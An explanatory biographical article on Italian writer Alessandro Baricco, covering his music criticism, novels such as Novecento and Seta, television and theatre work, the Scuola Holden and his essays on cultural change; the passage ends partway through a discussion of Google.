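# Alessandro Baricco: novelist, founder of the Scuola Holden and essayist on digital culture

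## Who is Alessandro Baricco, and how did a music critic become a novelist?

Alessandro Baricco (born in Turin in 1958) is an Italian novelist, playwright and essayist who started out writing about classical music. His best-known works of fiction are *Novecento* (1994), a stage monologue about a pianist who never leaves an ocean liner, and *Seta* (1996, in English *Silk*), a short novel about a French trader in silkworm eggs. He has also presented television programmes and co-founded the Scuola Holden, a storytelling school in Turin. Two books of essays, *I barbari* (2006) and *The Game* (2018), won him a second audience as a commentator on technology because they treat the habits that came with the internet, which others saw as decay, as a new civilisation with its own logic. Journalists now ask him about technology as readily as about novels. At the Guadalajara book fair in Mexico in November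 2026, he defended the use of artificial intelligence, as Méndez reported in *Alessandro Baricco critica los valores de Pinocho* (2026).

The way of thinking behind those essays is older than the web, and Baricco tried it out first on concert audiences.

### Philosophy, piano and criticism

Baricco earned a diploma in piano and a philosophy degree in Turin under Gianni Vattimo. Vattimo (1936–2023) was an Italian philosopher and reader of Nietzsche and Heidegger who argued that philosophy has no final foundations, only interpretations that each age inherits and reworks. He called this "weak thought" and saw the loss of strong certainties as more a liberation than a disaster.

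Baricco did not make a career of the piano but wrote about music instead. He told reporters in Guadalajara that he would have liked to be an instrumentalist, a conductor or even a rock star, but that he had no talent for playing and so put his love of music into his prose, according to Góchez's *Alessandro Baricco llama a compartir la emoción de la música clásica* (2026). Since he has a diploma, he presumably meant that he did not have enough talent to make a living from it. His first book, *Il genio in fuga* (1988), is a study of Rossini's operas, and he worked as a critic for two national newspapers, *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. From 1993 to 1996 he wrote a weekly column in *La Stampa* on the show of the week. He named it after the American circus showman Barnum, and the publisher Feltrinelli collected the pieces in two volumes, according to the Spanish selection, Baricco's *Barnum*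 (2011).

Baricco worked as a music critic and a novelist at the same time, rather than moving from one to the other. His first novel came out in 1991, a year before his main book on music and two years before the column. The same theory underlies his criticism and his fiction.

### What *L'anima di Hegel* argues

Baricco sets out that theory in *L'anima di Hegel e le mucche del Wisconsin* (1992), "Hegel's soul and the cows of Wisconsin". The cows refer to an experiment at the University of Wisconsin, where scientists had found that cows gave more milk when they heard Bach, Mozart, Chopin or Beethoven. According to Rojas's *Baricco, la novela y la historia* (2026), Baricco used the finding to tease people who mourned the decline of classical music as the end of all higher values. The title also refers to the German philosopher Hegel, whose lectures on aesthetics present music as the art that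 addresses the inner life most directly. The same symphony can move a listener deeply or raise a milk yield, and it is not obvious that anything in the music itself determines which.

Baricco makes a serious argument out of this in the chapter on interpretation. In the French edition, *L'âme de Hegel et les vaches du Wisconsin* (1998), the chapter opens with the philosopher Theodor Adorno's remark that works of art await their interpretation. Baricco uses the remark to define art. He argues that every piece of music begins as a product for consumption, whatever its composer intended. It becomes art only when players, listeners and critics interpret it, looking for something beyond what it plainly states and so giving it a second life. "Cultivated" music, his term for what English speakers call serious or classical music, therefore refers to a way of listening, and the term could in principle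 come to apply to any repertoire.

Baricco argues that much of Mozart's output had the same purpose as pop singles, and that *The Marriage of Figaro* was the equivalent of an intelligent, well-made Hollywood film. He thinks rock or jazz may one day attract the kind of listening that Beethoven gets. In his view, obscurity doesn't give a piece merit, and one that stays out of the market and that nobody interprets is just a commercial product that failed to sell. He also argues that a masterpiece can lose its rank. An advertiser had used Beethoven's Seventh Symphony to sell toilet paper without any trouble, and he concludes from this that no work can survive the deafness of its listeners.

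Baricco then turns to fidelity. A library can store a book without interpreting it, but music exists only while someone plays it, and nobody can play without interpreting. Musicians therefore fear betraying the original and losing it for good. Baricco replies that there is no original. Pianos, halls and manners have changed, and modern listeners come to Beethoven having already heard Brahms, Mahler, Madonna and advertising jingles. He slightly distrusts these easy arguments because they might encourage people to reconstruct the old instruments. The argument he cares about is that a work reaches us altered by everything earlier ages did to it, and nobody can now undo those changes. Beethoven's sonatas were already something else by the time Liszt played them to the public.

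For Baricco, players are free because interpretation requires them to invent something that does not exist yet, the text as it exists in their own age. Interpretation in this sense has little to do with playing "with feeling". His model is the Canadian pianist Glenn Gould, who went very far from the written score and yet seemed to follow the music where it was heading.

The book is at its most ambitious on modernity. Baricco argues that classical music came from a world that believed in unity. Its harmony and forms let listeners feel strong and frightening things while guaranteeing that order would return. Modern life has no such centre. It looks like an explosion, but people make sense of the fragments by joining them into temporary constellations, and the same fragment can belong to several at once. Baricco calls this a "weak" organisation, an adjective that brings Vattimo to mind, and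 insists that it is not chaos. He thinks a truly modern performance has to break a work open and let its pieces enter new constellations, which the concert public experiences as vandalism. That public, he writes, has learned to fear modernity but never to desire it, and contemporary composers have made this worse by limiting the emotion and pleasure in their music.

Elsewhere in the book, Baricco presents Puccini and Mahler as composers who had already responded to the public's desire for spectacle. *Il caso Baricco*, Nicewicz's doctoral thesis for the universities of Padua and Warsaw, traces to this book Baricco's conviction that the present is above all spectacle and that a writer has to tell it through spectacle, an approach he follows in his novels.

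Baricco's attack on inherited rank is strong, and the toilet paper is better evidence than it looks. His argument is weaker when he says that only works which point beyond themselves set off the instinct to interpret. If so, some works have a quality that others lack, and he has brought back the superiority he rejected. He is also unfair to players of period instruments. Someone who performs Beethoven on an old fortepiano for a modern audience is also inventing "this text in this age", and by his own test that ought to count.

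### A return to music

Thirty-three years later, Baricco returned to the subject with *Breve storia eretica della Musica Classica* (2025), a "brief heretical history of classical music" whose Spanish translation he presented in Guadalajara in November 2026. The book grew out of a lecture-concert at the 2024 Spoleto festival and also became a podcast, and Baricco once launched it from the DJ booth of a nightclub, as Casas notes in *Alessandro Baricco*, a review for the Spanish music magazine *Rockdelux*. Casas describes the 1992 book as an essay of suspicion and the new one as an adventure story.

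Its thesis is that Europe invented its classical music because musicians had no surviving Greek model to copy, while Renaissance sculptors and architects had ancient remains in front of them. In Guadalajara, Baricco described this music as a portrait of Europeans and their way of being, as Vázquez Garza understood him in *FIL de Guadalajara* (2026).

In the book, Baricco describes the invention in stages. In what he calls the First Music, sound reflects the harmony of nature. A period of Disorder follows, and then Classical Music proper, in which people take possession of sounds and impose their own rules on them. One turning point is equal temperament, the modern way of tuning a piano. It divides the octave into twelve equal steps, each of which multiplies the frequency by the twelfth root of two, about 1.0595. Composers can then move freely among all the keys, but with intervals that are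 slightly out of tune. Seven steps, for example, give a fifth with a ratio of 1.4983 instead of the pure 1.5. Casas likes that Baricco presents this as a historical choice that involved losses, since most listeners take it for a fact of nature.

Reviewers have been less impressed by the book's heresy. Casas observes that it follows the usual order, from the Greeks to Stravinsky and Schoenberg, that Chopin, Schubert, Schumann, Tchaikovsky, Liszt and Paganini share a single line, and that Baricco raises the dominance of men and elites in this history only near the end. Cesare Cherchi was much harsher in Nazione Indiana's *Storia “emetica” della musica. Alessandro Baricco e gli abissi della divulgazione* (2025), whose title puns on "heretical" and "emetic". He points out that the new periods are the old ones with new labels (Disorder, for instance, is the baroque) and complains of factual slips,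 such as the claim that two strings, one twice as long as the other, give "the same sound". Cherchi is right that they give two different pitches, an octave apart, but this complaint is easier to answer than the one about labels, because musicians call both pitches by the same name and Baricco's phrase is therefore more loose than absurd.

### From opera to fiction

Baricco explained where his fiction comes from in a public conversation with the novelist Luca Doninelli in March 2000, transcribed in Centro Culturale di Milano's *La parola e la scrittura* (2000). He said he respects writers who were formed by books but is a different kind of writer. His own influences, he said, included Mickey Mouse comics, the films of Sergio Leone and the tennis of John McEnroe, who hit balls along impossible trajectories.

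Opera was the music that mattered most to Baricco, though he hated it until he was nineteen or twenty and only then loved it, for the years that count. It makes people cry even though it seems that it shouldn't work, with a very large soprano singing rhymed words of love while looking at the conductor. Music gave him the habit of writing aloud, so that he hears the breath of a sentence as he writes it. It also gave him a sense of scale. He told Doninelli that short stories do not suit him, just as quartets may not suit a composer of operas, because he needs twenty-five moves rather than three to flush out the enemy.

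*Castelli di rabbia* (1991, in English *Lands of Glass*) has that operatic abundance. It is set in Quinnipak, an imaginary nineteenth-century town. Mr Rail, who owns the glassworks, buys a locomotive and dreams of a perfectly straight railway for it. The musician Pekisch builds the "humanophone", an instrument made of townspeople who each sing one note. An architect, Hector Horeau, wants to build an enormous glass palace. Baricco cuts between these obsessions in short scenes and changes of voice, much as a composer brings themes in and out. Critics reviewed the novel favourably, and in 1995 the French translation won the Prix Médicis étranger, a prize for foreign fiction.

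*Oceano mare* (1993, *Ocean Sea*) is set at an inn by the sea. Plasson, a painter, is looking for the place where the sea begins. Bartleboom, a scholar, is trying to find where it ends, and writes love letters to a woman he has yet to meet. A girl who is too frightened to live has come for a cure. The middle part describes a shipwreck and a raft on which the survivors kill one another, recalling the wreck of the French frigate *Medusa* in 1816. In the last part, revenge comes to the inn. The book won the Viareggio prize. Its back cover said it could be read as suspense, prose poem, philosophical tale or adventure, and claimed that its technique had no models or masters. Nicewicz calls this claim false. The parallel with the *Medusa* and the names "Bartleboom" and "Almayer" (the inn), which echo characters in Melville and Conrad, support that judgement.

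*Novecento* began when the actor Eugenio Allegri wanted to work with Baricco and the director Gabriele Vacis. The three met at Vacis's country house, where Baricco told the others two stories. The first was about a man who is born on a liner in the age of the great ships and never gets off. The second was about a man with too many desires who gets rid of them one by one, until he has only a difficult billiard shot left for his last days. They answered with roughly "not bad", which is high praise in Turin, and Baricco wrote the text in three months.

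He wrote the first story, narrated by a trumpeter from the ship's band. Sailors find a baby on board and name him after the new century. The boy becomes an astonishing pianist and beats the jazz player Jelly Roll Morton in a musical duel. The one time he sets out to go ashore, he stops on the gangway and turns back, and at the end he stays on the ship when its owners blow it up. But the second story also appears near the end, when the pianist explains how he put a spell on his desires, one after another, to bear his life on board. Baricco came to think this passage was a mistake because it belonged to another story. It stayed because Allegri felt the audience's hold on him most strongly at that moment and refused to give it up.

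The text sold over a million copies in sixteen years. Giuseppe Tornatore filmed it in 1998 as *La leggenda del pianista sull'oceano* (*The Legend of 1900*), with music by Ennio Morricone. Baricco met Tornatore two or three times before selling the rights and took no part in making the film. It left out the spell on the desires, apparently to his relief. When Doninelli called the pianist a metaphor for modern life, Baricco denied having planned one. He said he had liked the story and followed it, and found out only afterwards, from other people's faces, that it was a map of something they knew.

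*Seta* is far smaller in scale than *Castelli di rabbia*, with tiny chapters, some less than a page long. Hervé Joncour, a young Frenchman who was meant for the army, trades in silkworm eggs, and when disease ruins the supply he has to travel to Japan and smuggle eggs out. There he becomes obsessed with a girl in the house of a local lord, though the two never speak. Back in France he receives a passionate letter in Japanese, and years later he learns that his wife composed it. Each time Joncour sets out, Baricco repeats the account of the journey almost word for word, changing one or two details, so that it works like a refrain. He told Doninelli that he has always been obsessed with people who travel back and forth like a pendulum, and that *Seta* is based on that idea.

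Rojas reads *Silk* as the work of a novelist writing as a historian. The story opens in 1861, with Flaubert writing *Salammbô* and Lincoln fighting a war whose end he would not see, and the narrator later notes the opening of the Suez Canal. Baricco announced that the book was neither a novel nor a tale but a *storia*, which means both "story" and "history" in Italian. Rojas relies on the second meaning, perhaps too heavily, because the silent girl and the lord who appears from nowhere belong to a fable, even if the dates and prices are from the nineteenth century.

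*City* (1999) includes a western in homage to the American novelist Cormac McCarthy, and Baricco returned to the western with *Abel* (2023). His books between the two include *Senza sangue* (2002), *Questa storia* (2005), *Emmaus* (2009), *Mr Gwyn* (2011) and *La Sposa giovane* (2015).

### The dispute with the critics

Baricco recalled that critics liked his first two novels and that everything changed with the third, *Seta*. Nicewicz partly supports this account. Established critics such as Maria Corti and Goffredo Fofi welcomed the early books, and Fofi later decided that a great talent had given in to fashion and the market. But the literary historian Giulio Ferroni disliked Baricco's work from the start. He granted that Baricco had some talent, but found his prose cloying and glossy, with an empty pathos underneath, and thought he was always winking at the reader. Fulvio Senardi saw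 the novels as the triumph of literature as rhetoric, exercises for a virtuoso who is after effects. Others called the work kitsch or compared it to advertising. Baricco had worked in advertising and remembered it as an ugly period of his life.

In 2006 Baricco answered his critics in *La Repubblica*, objecting to their manners as much as their judgement. He said prominent critics dismissed his books in passing while writing about other authors, but never reviewed them. If they thought his novels were bad, he wanted a full negative review that gave reasons. The demand was fair, and also shrewd, because a best-selling author has little to lose by asking for a bad review. Within days the same newspaper ran an article on "the Baricco case".

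He had already given a fuller defence in Milan. Reviewers kept writing that he "writes too well", as if a writer ought to be good without knowing it. Baricco described a customer in Japan who picks a dish of spaghetti from the wax models in a restaurant window, then complains that the real plate is paler and has less bacon. He argued that for this customer the wax is the authentic dish, because it is what he came in for. Similarly, someone who had one minute to explain nostalgia to a Martian would probably describe a scene from a film rather than their own memories. In Baricco's view, most people now reach what is real to them through artifice, and an honest writer lets the artifice show. This extends his argument about Beethoven, that there is no original behind the performance, to fiction, where he sees no natural feeling behind the story that a plainer style would reach.

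So Baricco and Ferroni would both call the novels artificial, but they differ on whether that is a fault. Baricco's defence does not adequately answer the charge that the novels are empty. Mozart and Flaubert, whom he cites, prove that an artificial work can get at what is essential, but nobody had denied that. The question was whether *his* books do, and he has tended to answer it by finding fault with the reader. In an online chat in 2003 he said that nothing is kitsch in itself, only in the wrong surroundings. The towering hairdo of the circus star Moira Orfei suits her, he said, but would be kitsch on his mother. Critics see kitsch in his novels, he argued, because they cannot enter the world of the novels. That may be true of some critics, but the argument makes the books immune to criticism, since anyone who objects has by definition failed to enter their world.

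University critics have mostly discussed Baricco as an example of wider trends, and have been less interested in whether he is good. Alberto Casadei thinks that in the mid-1990s a "Baricco model" took over in Italian fiction from that of Umberto Eco, whose *Il nome della rosa* (*The Name of the Rose*, 1980) had made learned, ironic quotation popular. Baricco still borrows from everywhere, but he wants to move readers more than to flatter their knowledge, and he uses anything from comic-strip humour to high pathos to do it. Casadei critically compares the result to a cabinet of curiosities with no door to the outside. Silvia Contarini lists the features that place the novels in postmodern fiction, including a mixture of high and popular culture and a playful use of the past. Monica Jansen is more generous to *Castelli di rabbia*, which she reads as an odd consumer product, meant both to exist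 within the society of spectacle and to resist it.

Nicewicz thinks that the resistance tends to fail. Baricco uses spectacle to keep art from becoming another easy purchase, but this often produces very refined merchandise, which she calls a trap he may have set for himself. By the standard of *L'anima di Hegel*, this would be no disgrace, because in that book every work begins as merchandise and needs someone to interpret it.

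## What did Baricco do on television, on stage and at the Scuola Holden?

Baricco argued in 1992 that a piece of music becomes art only when somebody interprets it. On that view, opera needed interpreters who could reach people outside the opera house. He tried to be one from 1993, and soon did the same for novels.

### Opera and novels on Rai Tre

Baricco was one of the first three presenters of *Radio Tre Suite*, a state radio programme. According to Nicewicz, he later said that on television he did what he had practised there. The main difference was that the public reacted far more to his television work.

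His first television programme was *L'amore è un dardo* ("Love is a dart"), a series about opera broadcast in 1993 on Rai Tre, the third channel of the Italian public broadcaster. The title sounds like a mishearing of "l'amore ond'ardo" ("the love with which I burn"), a line in Verdi's *Il trovatore*. Listeners often mishear lyrics like this, so it was a friendly title for a programme on an art that many Italians found forbidding.

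*Pickwick, del leggere e dello scrivere* ("on reading and writing") followed in 1994, with the journalist Giovanna Zucconi as co-presenter. Its ten episodes ran on Sundays at nine in the evening from 10 April to 26 June, according to the online database TheTVDB. Baricco retold modern novels rather than reviewing them, which gave viewers some of the pleasure of a book before they opened it. His choices included Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* and Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. The programme also featured interviews with writers and essayists, including Claudio Magris, Dacia Maraini and Baricco's old teacher Vattimo.

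Nicewicz attributes the success of these programmes to his warm, slightly hoarse voice, his charm and his gift for talking about difficult things in an entertaining way. They made him famous but also earned him enemies. Baricco has said that he was one of the first Italian writers to live as this kind of public figure, and that in the early 1990s being better-looking than other writers was enough to get into the papers. After a few years he had had enough. He gave few interviews and stopped presenting his books in public, but he turned to the theatre, admitting that someone like him finds another outlet for his narcissism.

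### *Totem*, Mozart and the *Iliad*

Baricco's play *Davila Roa*, which Luca Ronconi directed in Rome in April 1997, was a failure. Critics attacked it, and Baricco later called it the worst thing he had written, though he thought there was something brilliant in it somewhere.

*Totem*, which Baricco created in January 1997 with Gabriele Vacis, the director of *Novecento*, and Roberto Tarasco, did much better. Each show ran over two evenings, and they performed it seven or eight times a year. They chose pages, music and stories that they thought wonderful or important, or at least worth remembering. They explained some pieces, simply performed others and retold others from beginning to end, as they did with Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*. The material ranged from Euripides, Dickens and the death of Schumann to Raymond Carver, Woody Guthrie and Bruce Springsteen. It changed every time, and they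 often settled on it only the day before. They had a running order but no script, which Baricco compared to playing jazz. In December 1998 Rai Due, the second public channel, broadcast *Totem* in prime time. Years later he described both *Totem* and *Pickwick* as simply a way to spread high culture.

In January 2004 Baricco gave three lectures on the German critic Walter Benjamin at the Palladium theatre in Rome, with the university Roma Tre. The next year he lectured there for three evenings on García Márquez, Carver and the Italian novelist Beppe Fenoglio. Feltrinelli published *Palladium Lectures* as a book with two DVDs in 2013, according to Tenderstories' profile of him.

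Baricco's March 2004 lecture on Mozart's Symphony in G minor, K. 550, is a good example of how he explained music. He compared the symphony to a murderer and its stages to the rooms the murderer had passed through. The listener had to track him down by the traces he had left there.

The first movement suits this kind of listening. The figure to follow has three notes, two short and one longer. The violins play it three times at the very start, over a restless accompaniment in the violas, and then leap upwards. The second theme is in B flat major instead of G minor and leaves the figure out, but the woodwind pass it back and forth before the section ends. Mozart then moves the opening theme to the remote key of F sharp minor, shifts it down into the basses and breaks it up until little more than the three notes remains. The second theme, the one bright part of the movement, returns towards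 the end in G minor and now sounds dark.

Someone who has never heard of sonata form, the usual plan of such a movement, can follow all of this because the comparison to a manhunt gives them a reason to remember a small detail and wait for it to return. But K. 550 has no culprit to unmask at the end, so listeners who take the comparison too literally will be waiting for a solution that Mozart didn't write.

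Baricco read from his novel *City* at the Romaeuropa festival in 2002, comparing the book to a big fridge from which you take a story when you are hungry. For *Il racconto dell'Iliade*, which he presented there in 2003, he removed the gods and had the characters narrate the war in the first person. The book, *Omero, Iliade*, came out a year later. In 2007 he closed the series with *Moby Dick Reading*, with the writer Stefano Benni and the actors Paolo Rossi and Clive Russell. Baricco said he had picked an "impossible" text for the finale, and that this kind of show needs solemn works that everyone has in their blood.

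In *Lezione 21* (2008), his first film as a director, Baricco returned to Beethoven. Mondrian Kilroy, an eccentric professor from *City*, argues in his twenty-first lecture that the Ninth Symphony is overrated. The film turns the argument about inherited rank in *L'anima di Hegel* into a story. Baricco still takes opera to unusual places. In September 2026 he gave a "courtyard *Traviata*" in a plant of the coffee company Kimbo, and in November he met students in Melito, north of Naples, according to Zazoom's *Baricco incontra studenti* (2026).

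### Does this make things too easy?

Giulio Ferroni sarcastically called Baricco a "revealer of depth", a man who shows that difficult things are really easy and gains prestige because only he seems able to bring them to the surface. Goffredo Fofi thought he too often wanted to please a large public when he should have been explaining things to it. Nicewicz adds that Baricco cut Melville and Conrad for public readings as though people today could not cope with the originals, and that he put his own surname next to Homer's.

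Ferroni's description would fit many excellent teachers, since most of their work is making hard things easier. The more important test is whether the audience can carry on without the teacher. Someone who has tracked three notes through K. 550 can do the same with another symphony, so the lecture has taught them something. An *Iliad* without gods is harder to defend in this way, because the gods cause much of what happens in Homer, and people who know only Baricco's version will picture a different war.

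Baricco also argued that wide circulation does art no harm, because copies create what Benjamin called a work's "aura", the sense that it is a unique object in front of us. Most visitors to the Louvre marvel at the *Mona Lisa* because they have seen it on tea towels and drinking glasses all their lives. Baricco considers Benjamin a genius who found the right question, but he rejects Benjamin's answer that mechanical reproduction destroys the aura.

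Yet in one of his newspaper columns Baricco had lamented that perfume advertisements, hotel lobbies and dentists' waiting rooms had slowly killed Ravel's *Boléro* and Vivaldi's *Spring*. Nicewicz finds it odd that he nevertheless saw no problem in rewriting the *Iliad*. Baricco could answer that he interprets the poem, while a waiting room only plays the tune, but he would then have to give up his argument about the *Mona Lisa*, because a tea towel doesn't interpret anything either.

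By early 2009 Baricco had been running his own school for fifteen years. That February, he called in *La Repubblica* for an end to public money for the theatre and said it would be better to invest in schools and television. Eugenio Scalfari, the newspaper's founder, replied within days, and Baricco answered in March.

### The Scuola Holden from Corso Dante to Borgo Dora

Five friends in their thirties founded the Scuola Holden in Turin: Baricco, Antonella Parigi, Dalia Oggero, Marco San Pietro and Alberto Jona. They named it after Holden Caulfield, the narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye*, who keeps getting expelled from schools. According to Torino Film Festival's *Scuola Holden Award*, they wanted to create a school that could never expel him.

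Accounts differ on whether Baricco and his friends founded the Scuola Holden in 1993 or 1994. Eunews, reporting on a talk he gave in Brussels, said he was thirty-five at the time, which suggests 1993, since he turned thirty-six in January 1994. The friends may well have begun planning in 1993, but the school counts from 1994 and held its thirtieth birthday party in September 2024 (Scuola Holden, 2024).

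Baricco said that he wanted to train narrators, as opposed to writers, playwrights or directors, so the early two-year course covered publishing, cinema, theatre, television, advertising, journalism and the internet, according to Filmitalia. At first the school had about sixty students on the main course and a few hundred on shorter ones, and it occupied part of an Art Nouveau building in Corso Dante, near the Po, according to Turismo Torino's *Scuola Holden*. Its visitors included Harold Bloom, Abraham Yehoshua and Roberto Saviano. The school also reached people outside Turin through *Saper scrivere*, a writing course that *La Repubblica* and *L'Espresso* sold as a weekly book and DVD.

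In 2013 the school moved to the former Cavalli barracks in Piazza Borgo Dora, part of Turin's old military arsenal, where workers once made bombs. It now had six colleges, and the average age of its students was twenty-three. Applicants had to tell a story in any medium they liked, according to Cineuropa's *Scuola Holden* (2014). By March 2018 the main course had 328 students, more than five times as many as when the school was in Corso Dante.

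The Feltrinelli group, which had published many of Baricco's books, took a majority stake in the Scuola Holden in 2019. Baricco kept 25.5 per cent, the food retailer Eataly 16 per cent and the manager Andrea Guerra 7 per cent. Feltrinelli acquired the whole school in February 2024.

In September 2019 the school, which had once done without marks and exams, opened a three-year course called Academy. Its diploma is equivalent to an Italian university degree in the arts, music and performance (DAMS). A separate two-year master's-level course, Original, has colleges for writing, cinema, drama, story design and international students. The school also offers short and online courses and training for companies, according to the Turin book fair, Salone del Libro.

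In September 2026 the novelist Paolo Giordano opened a new teaching section at the Scuola Holden called Sguardi ("gazes") and planned a course for adults within it, according to Libero 24x7's *Paolo Giordano*. On 30 October the school held a public "night of stories" with sixteen artists, announced in Zazoom's *È la Notte delle Storie* (2026).

### Contemporary humanities in the classroom

Baricco calls the school's approach "contemporary humanities", a humanistic education fitted to digital culture. Martino Gozzi, a former student who had become the school's teaching director, gives the best account of what this means in practice. Martínez (2018) interviewed him in Turin for *Escuela Holden, donde aprender a contar historias*.

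The school's course map looked like an underground railway map. Each line was a college, such as writing, cinema or journalism, and students had to cross all the other lines to reach the end of their own. A student who came to write novels therefore also worked with theatre, television series and digital storytelling. A digital student might spend a day with drones, and a reporter might have to cover baseball. Gozzi reasoned that all these forms grow out of one art, storytelling, so students of each can learn from the others.

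His best example is an exercise in "literary architecture", in which students built a scale model of a book's structure. A model of *Seta* might be one long corridor that the visitor has to walk repeatedly, with a single object moved each time. Gozzi said students found the task senseless at first, but by the end they could use the model to explain how the book worked. The exercise makes them think about how a story is built without relying on its plot. The school also brought in architects and composers to talk about form in their own arts.

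Teachers usually started with practice and taught rules later, if at all. They did not tell students the syllabus in advance, because they wanted to surprise them. They gave no marks. A student wrote something, the teacher responded aloud and the student rewrote it. Most classes had between thirteen and eighteen students, and some second-year groups had as few as six.

In a typical American creative-writing degree, students specialise in fiction or poetry, discuss one another's drafts in a weekly group and finish with a book-length manuscript. Their teachers are also writers, many with permanent university posts. The Holden also has small groups and plenty of criticism, but it mixes the media and has no permanent professors. In 2018 it expected about 250 visiting teachers, nearly one for every student. These directors, editors, agents and journalists taught for a few days and then went back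 to work. Every year the staff threw out the programme and started again, and Gozzi compared the school to a mandala, a sand picture that Buddhist monks make with great care and then sweep away.

The Taormina book festival Taobuk describes *The Game* as the "intellectual preface" to the principles that Baricco applied to Academy. In the book, he argues that people now gain experience by moving quickly between many points, and the Holden had its students move between the arts in a similar way. But the underground map dates from the move in 2013, five years before the book. The school seems to have been practising contemporary humanities for some time before Baricco wrote the theory, and Academy then turned that practice into a degree.

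### Complaints about the school

Gozzi said that academics distrusted the school for a long time. Italian universities in the 1990s were closed and had no workshops, and a school centred on narration seemed almost revolutionary.

The school's broad definition of its subject is a better reason for suspicion. Baricco defines storytelling as what remains of reality once you take away the facts. Gozzi thought that choosing clothes or driving a car already tells people a story about who we are, and when the school asked some thirty of its teachers to define storytelling, they did not agree on an answer. By a definition this broad, a sales team needs narrators as much as a publisher does, and the school trains sales staff and managers. Martínez also sat in on a class about advertisements for Barilla pasta. Baricco himself wrote Barilla's anniversary commercial in 2002, with Wim Wenders as director.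 But a company that pays for a story usually wants a particular ending, and Holden Caulfield, the school's namesake, might not have wanted to learn to write that way.

The Holden's large number of teachers is probably its best protection against the common criticism that writing schools turn out writers who all sound alike. The teachers contradict one another, which forces students to make up their own minds. Gozzi also said that two years among classmates teach students to recognise their own voice, and that this matters more than any star who comes to teach.

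scrolloergodubito, who took the television course in 2018–2020, complains in *A daily in a Scuola Holden* that there was no clear formal teaching plan and that one teacher often disliked students' writing but could not tell them why or what to improve. Gozzi would defend the missing plan as deliberate. He knew that the freedom disoriented some students, who begged for rules and marks, but he thought they had to learn independence. This doesn't answer the complaint about the teacher, because students at a school without marks have only spoken criticism to go on, and an unexplained "I don't like it" is worse than a mark.

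The same student noticed that some lessons were repeated over the years with small variations, which doesn't fit well with Gozzi's mandala. This is one person's experience of one course, but it points to a real risk in the method. A visiting director may know what works on a film set but not how to explain it to a beginner, whereas Baricco had made his name on television by explaining things well.

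## How did Baricco's essays on cultural change lead to The Game?

Baricco also wrote explanatory pieces for newspapers, and their subject soon widened from music and books to the way people live. According to Nicewicz, he said around 2000 that solitary work at home was not enough for him, and that the same drive made him try to be an active citizen and say what he didn't like. The essays that followed share the idea, as Casas sums it up, that what looks like the end of a world is usually a change of form, which Baricco calls a mutation. But he changed his mind about what causes a mutation.

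### Globalisation as a story

*Next* (2002) is a short book on globalisation. It came out the year after the G8 summit in Genoa, where police fought protesters and a carabiniere shot dead a young demonstrator, Carlo Giuliani. Everyone had an opinion about globalisation, but people struggled to define it, so Baricco asked them for examples. They said that you can find Coca-Cola anywhere, that Tibetan monks are on the internet, that a car's parts come from several continents and that anyone can buy shares on any stock exchange. When he checked, he found that many of the examples were exaggerated or applied to very few people.

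Baricco concluded that globalisation was partly a projection. Foreign trade, colonialism and modernisation were all old, and people used the new word when they combined them into one great collective adventure. He didn't think this made it a lie. The railways of the American West needed investors and settlers to believe in a prosperous country before it existed, and it came to exist because enough of them did. In Baricco's account, people with capital always want a bigger market, and they get one by persuading others that it is already there.

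The comparison explains well how an idea can come true because people believe in it, but it is less useful for understanding the people who lose as a result. The Plains peoples already lived in the West, and the army removed them regardless of whether they believed in the railways.

### Wine, football and books

Baricco wrote *I barbari* in instalments that ran in *La Repubblica* from May to October 2006. Educated people around him were complaining of a barbarian invasion, and he decided to examine the areas of culture that the barbarians had overrun, starting with wine. By "barbarians" he meant people whose new habits seem to wreck an older culture but are building another.

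Baricco says that for centuries great wine belonged to a small part of the world, mainly France and Italy, and to people who had grown up with it. They knew which hillside and year to choose, how long to keep a bottle and what to eat with it. Most of their neighbours drank much rougher wine. After the Second World War, American soldiers who had discovered wine in Europe wanted more of it at home, and Californian growers began to make it for them.

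Fermenting grape juice gives off heat, and if it gets too hot the yeast dies and the finer aromas escape, so growers in cool regions had a natural advantage. Baricco points to air conditioning, which let people make decent wine in hot places such as California, Chile and Australia. He calls the result "Hollywood wine", which is strong, round and pleasant from the first sip, and goes with almost anything. Its label names a grape such as Chardonnay or Merlot, whereas a Burgundy label names a village and the buyer has to know the rest. The American critic Robert Parker gave wines marks out of a hundred, so a buyer could choose by the score alone. Eventually French and Italian growers started making this kind of wine too.

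Baricco finds the same pattern in every village. A technical innovation breaks a caste's privilege and opens an activity to new people. Business moves into the larger market, and the product becomes simpler, more spectacular and easier to understand anywhere, but loses what the connoisseurs called its soul. Baricco thinks they are right about the loss but overlook the millions of people who are drinking something quite good for the first time.

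A 1976 blind tasting in Paris supports Baricco's argument. The British wine merchant Steven Spurrier asked French experts to compare French and Californian wines, and they ranked a Californian first among both the reds and the whites, so they could not reliably taste whatever soul French wine may have had. But drinkers have since moved beyond Hollywood wine to single vineyards, forgotten native grapes and cloudy "natural" wines, which have become fashionable, often with people who did not grow up with them. A simple Merlot may have led these drinkers to depth, which would be hard to reconcile with a theory in which depth goes out of use.

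Baricco's symbol of this change in football is Roberto Baggio on the bench. Coaches often left out Baggio, one of the most gifted Italian players of his time, because since the Dutch "total football" of the 1970s they had wanted players who could do a bit of everything and keep the ball moving. An artist who waits for his moment slows the others down. Baricco accepts that people buy more books than before, but says the new buyers prefer books whose instructions for use lie outside books, for instance in a film or on television, and value a novel as one stop on a longer journey. He knew this from experience, having supplied such instructions himself on *Pickwick*.

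### Breathing with Google's gills

Baricco found the general form of these changes in Google. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ranked web pages by the links between them, so nobody at Google had to judge what a page contained. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and its own score is roughly the sum of what it receives. For example, a page with a score of 6 and three links passes 2 to each. The method also allows for readers who get bored and jump to a page at random.

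Baricco concluded that for the barbarians the value of a thing lies in the routes that run through it. He wrote that meaning was "dissolving into a form that is mostly movement", which the Spanish writer Jorge Carrión (2020) quotes in *The virus and ‘The Game’*. In his view, people now understand what something is by asking what route it has travelled outside itself. People in the old culture looked for meaning by going deep into one thing, a habit Baricco thinks was itself fairly recent. The nineteenth-century middle class had no noble blood, so it based its claim to rank on effort and inner depth, and treated Beethoven's music as sacred. Baricco had already attacked that inheritance in *L'anima di Hegel*.

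Baricco is less convincing on Google itself. Page and Brin took their idea from academic citation, so the search engine he associates with the barbarians was based on an old scholarly practice. A link from a famous site is worth more than a link from an unknown one, just as a paper counts for more if important papers cite it.

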